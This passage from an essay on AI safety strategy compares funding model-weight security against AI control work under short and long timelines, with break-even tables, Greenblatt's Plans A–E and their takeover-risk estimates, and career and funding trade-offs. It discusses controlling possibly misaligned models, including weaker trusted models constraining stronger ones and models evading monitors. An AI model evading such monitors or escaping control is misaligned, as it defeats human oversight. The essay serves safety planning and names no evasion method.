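The break-even probability depends heavily on k. The next table varies k, keeps the other inputs fixed, and assumes a safe future is equally valuable on both timelines.

| Chance that a stolen copy causes no catastrophe (k) | Control's advantage on the short timeline | Security's advantage on the long timeline | Control is better if the short timeline is more likely than |
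|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 points | 3.80 points | 83% |
| 0.3 | 2.36 points | 2.06 points | 47% |
| 0.5 | 3.40 points | 0.90 points | 21% |
| 0.6 | 3.92 points | 0.32 points | 8% |
| 0.7 | 4.44 points | None: control is ahead by 0.26 | Any probability |

Two people who both give the short timeline a 40% chance could still choose differently if one thinks most thefts would end in disaster and the other thinks about half would. k also need not be the same on both timelines. If society has until 2035 to prepare for dangerous models, k might be 0.3 on the short timeline and 0.5 on the long one. The break-even probability would then be 28%.

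The assumed gains matter just as much. The table changes one assumption at a time, with k back at 0.3.

| Changed assumption | Control is better if the short timeline is more likely than |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| Control adds 0.03 instead of 0.06 on the short timeline | 71% |
| Security adds 0.06 instead of 0.02 on the short timeline | 68% |
| Security adds 0.03 instead of 0.06 on the long timeline | 14% |
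| Either kind of work adds 0.04 on either timeline | Any probability |
| Control starts at 0.7 instead of 0.5 on the short timeline | 50% |
| Security starts at 0.1 instead of 0.3 on the short timeline | 58% |

The starting chances affect the comparison less than the gains do. If a given amount of effort raised s and c by the same amount, control work would have the higher expected value on both timelines. For security work to have the higher value, that effort must raise s about 1.5 times as much as c on the short timeline, and about 1.2 times as much on the long one. Security work has the higher value on the long timeline in the original example only because the example assumes that effort raises s three times as much as c there.

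The gain of 0.06 from control on the short timeline may be too high. Forethought thinks that the most viable ways to prevent a takeover use weaker, trusted models to constrain stronger ones, and that these methods work less well when capabilities grow quickly, as they probably would after early automation. The gain of 0.02 from security may be too low, since a company could plausibly reach a middle security level within about a year. If control instead adds 0.03 and security adds 0.06 on the short timeline, security is better on both timelines (by 0.57 points on the short one).

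The gain from security on the long timeline could also be smaller than 0.06. Governments might pay for the slow work once they see its importance, and a private funder's contribution would then change less. If half of the assumed gain would have happened anyway, the funder should choose control whenever the short timeline has more than a 14% chance.

### Whether short timelines deserve extra weight

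Delaney lists reasons to favour each kind of timeline, but doesn't decide between them. On short timelines, few people will have had the chance to help, so each person's contribution counts for more. It is also easier to predict who will build powerful AI and how. Abandoning a plan for short timelines later is easier than speeding up a plan for long ones. On long timelines, people will have more senior jobs, and there will be time for work that has to happen in sequence, such as some treaties. A later American government might also be more willing to regulate AI.

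Two of Delaney's considerations depend on how high the overall risk is. If the risk is low, most of the danger may lie in unusually short timelines, which is a reason to concentrate on them. If it is very high, people may survive only when they have a long time to prepare. Someone might then do more good by working on long timelines, where success is possible, than on short ones, which are almost hopeless.

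Greenblatt favours prioritising short timelines. *Timelines to what?* summarises his case as two arguments: the problem is more neglected now than it will be once world leaders take it seriously, and people can target their work more precisely while they know which companies, methods and politicians are likely to be involved. A reply to Ord on the Effective Altruism Forum adds that work designed for short timelines usually remains useful if AI takes longer, while work designed for long timelines transfers less well to short ones.

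To quantify this view, the essay proposes weighting each period by how many of the important decisions about AI will fall in it and by how much influence a person will have over them. Greenblatt endorsed a rough distribution for the decisions, and the essay's author supplied the multipliers for influence.

| Period | Share of important decisions | Multiplier for influence | Share after weighting |
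|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

The author applies the shares to a two-year master's degree that starts in January 2027 and makes someone 40% more effective from 2029 to 2036. Without the multipliers, the student gives up 15% of the important decisions and gains the equivalent of 18% (0.4 × 45%), so the degree is worthwhile. With the multipliers, the student gives up 44% and gains about 17%, so the degree is no longer worthwhile. The author took the multipliers from a 2024 survey that asked a slightly different question, and says they may be totally wrong.

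Tripling the value of both control and security work on the short timeline lowers the break-even probability from 47% to 23%. This changes the result far more than Taylor's or MacAskill's estimates of the future do. But the tripling would double-count the number of other people who will be working on the problem if the gains already allowed for it.

Ord argues that most people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. Well-informed experts have disagreed for years, and many are very unsure of their own forecasts. Before the November update, Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts at virtually all intellectual work was 2030, but he also saw a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2050. Ord warns governments against choosing whichever credible date suits them, and against waiting for the uncertainty to clear, since it will probably last until it is too late to prepare.

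Ord wants governments, academics and civil society to do more to prepare for early AI, but suspects that people who already work on AI risk may be focusing on that scenario too heavily. For example, he thinks there is a one-in-five chance that transformative AI will arrive within five years, so a book that needs five years to have any effect keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. If someone's best option takes 5 to 10 years to produce results, he guesses that it will still be the best about half the time after they take AI timelines into account.

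In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord lists another mistake: choosing the plan that minimises regret when another would do more good. In the control and security example, someone who chooses security loses 2.36 points if the timeline turns out to be short, while someone who chooses control loses 2.06 if it turns out to be long. Minimising the worst possible regret therefore means choosing control, whatever the probabilities. But if the short timeline has a 30% chance, security is worth 2.56 points on average and control 1.83.

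One reply to Delaney argued that people should do short-timeline work now and long-timeline work later, since there will be time for it if AI takes longer. This is reasonable if automation comes in 2035, because a 30-month security project could start as late as 2032. It works less well if automation comes between the short timeline and 2035. A project that starts in late 2026 finishes in about mid-2029. If a funder waits until the end of 2028 to be sure the short timeline is wrong, the project finishes in mid-2031, which is too late if automation comes between those two finish dates. Greenblatt's 50% date of March 2031 is in that range, which an example with only two timelines leaves out.

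Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it assumes the crucial events will happen after 2027, or if it fails when they do. A company could avoid both problems by installing control measures and quick security improvements now while starting the design, vetting and chip work for stronger security.

### How much time people are willing to use

How much time there is for safety work depends on political will as well as the date of automation. In Greenblatt's five plans for dealing with misalignment, political will falls from Plan A to Plan E.

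| Plan | What happens | Time available for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Countries cooperate closely and slow AI down | About 10 years |
| B | The American government secures a lead and uses it for safety | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading company spends its own lead on safety | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside the company works with limited computing power | No lead set aside for safety |
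| E | Almost nobody makes a dedicated effort | Almost none |

Greenblatt thinks most effort should go into Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most. Under Plan E, he would focus on increasing political will.

Security work is worth more under Plan C than under Plan D, because under Plan C a theft could deprive the company of the few months it meant to spend on safety. The *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* assumes that the company's leaders under Plan C would accept major sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months. Under Plan D, a small team might do more good by monitoring and restricting the company's own models than by working on security. Plan A could give builders enough time to finish SL5 even if automation would otherwise have come in 2028.

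Political work can therefore compete with both security and control. Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, so a project that moved one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan A would lower the overall risk by 0.68 points. That is about the same as the 0.70-point gain from security on the short timeline in the example, although the two figures measure slightly different risks. It is less than a quarter of the gain from control on that timeline.

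### Fields, individuals and funders

The field as a whole doesn't have to choose between security and control. Suppose the two timelines in the original example are equally likely and a safe future is worth the same on both. One unit of effort is then worth 2.18 points on average if spent on control and 2.03 if spent on security. Two units of control would add 4.36 points if the second were as productive as the first, and one unit of each would add 4.29. (The second figure is slightly more than 2.18 + 2.03 because each kind of work makes the other more useful.)

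The best projects usually get funded first, so a second unit of control work will usually achieve less than the first. Splitting the effort between security and control is better if the second unit of control loses more than about 3% of its effect. If it achieved only half as much as the first, two units of control would add 3.27 points, and splitting would clearly be better. Under that assumption, splitting would do about as well as two units of control even if the short timeline had an 80% chance. A large field should therefore usually support both kinds of work, and people who disagree about timelines should disagree mainly about the proportions.

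Dividing work this way is harder for one person. Learning to design secure chips takes years, and so does learning to test whether a model can evade its monitors. Someone who spends half their time on each may never become good at either. Delaney thinks different people should specialise in different timelines even if they agree on the probabilities, with people at leading AI companies or in key government jobs focusing more on very short timelines and high-school students on longer ones.

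Differences in skill can easily matter more than disagreements about timelines. Two engineers who both give the short timeline a 50% chance could be right to choose different work. An engineer who is twice as productive in security as the example assumes, and no better at control, should choose security unless the short timeline is more than 77% likely. An engineer who is twice as productive only in control should choose control unless the short timeline is less than 12% likely.

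Changing fields also takes up a larger share of a short timeline. An engineer who starts retraining now and needs two years would finish in late 2028, just as the short timeline ended. Unless their existing skills are of little use, they should probably look for work that uses those skills instead. Someone who secures servers, for example, could help isolate a company's AI agents, which would serve both security and control.

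Funders can move money between fields more easily than researchers can move their skills, but they can't always hire skilled people in time. Suppose a shortage of people to hire means that a funder's grants achieve only a third as much on the short timeline as the example assumes, for both security and control work. The funder should then choose control only if the short timeline is more than 72% likely. This fits Forethought's advice that funders should focus on later dates than researchers who can start immediately.

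A funder also has to consider what others are funding. If AI companies are already spending heavily on monitoring their own agents, another monitoring grant may achieve much less than the first did. A neglected security project may then be the better choice, even for someone who expects automation in 2027, but it would have to produce something within a year, such as software that lets researchers run experiments without direct access to the weights.
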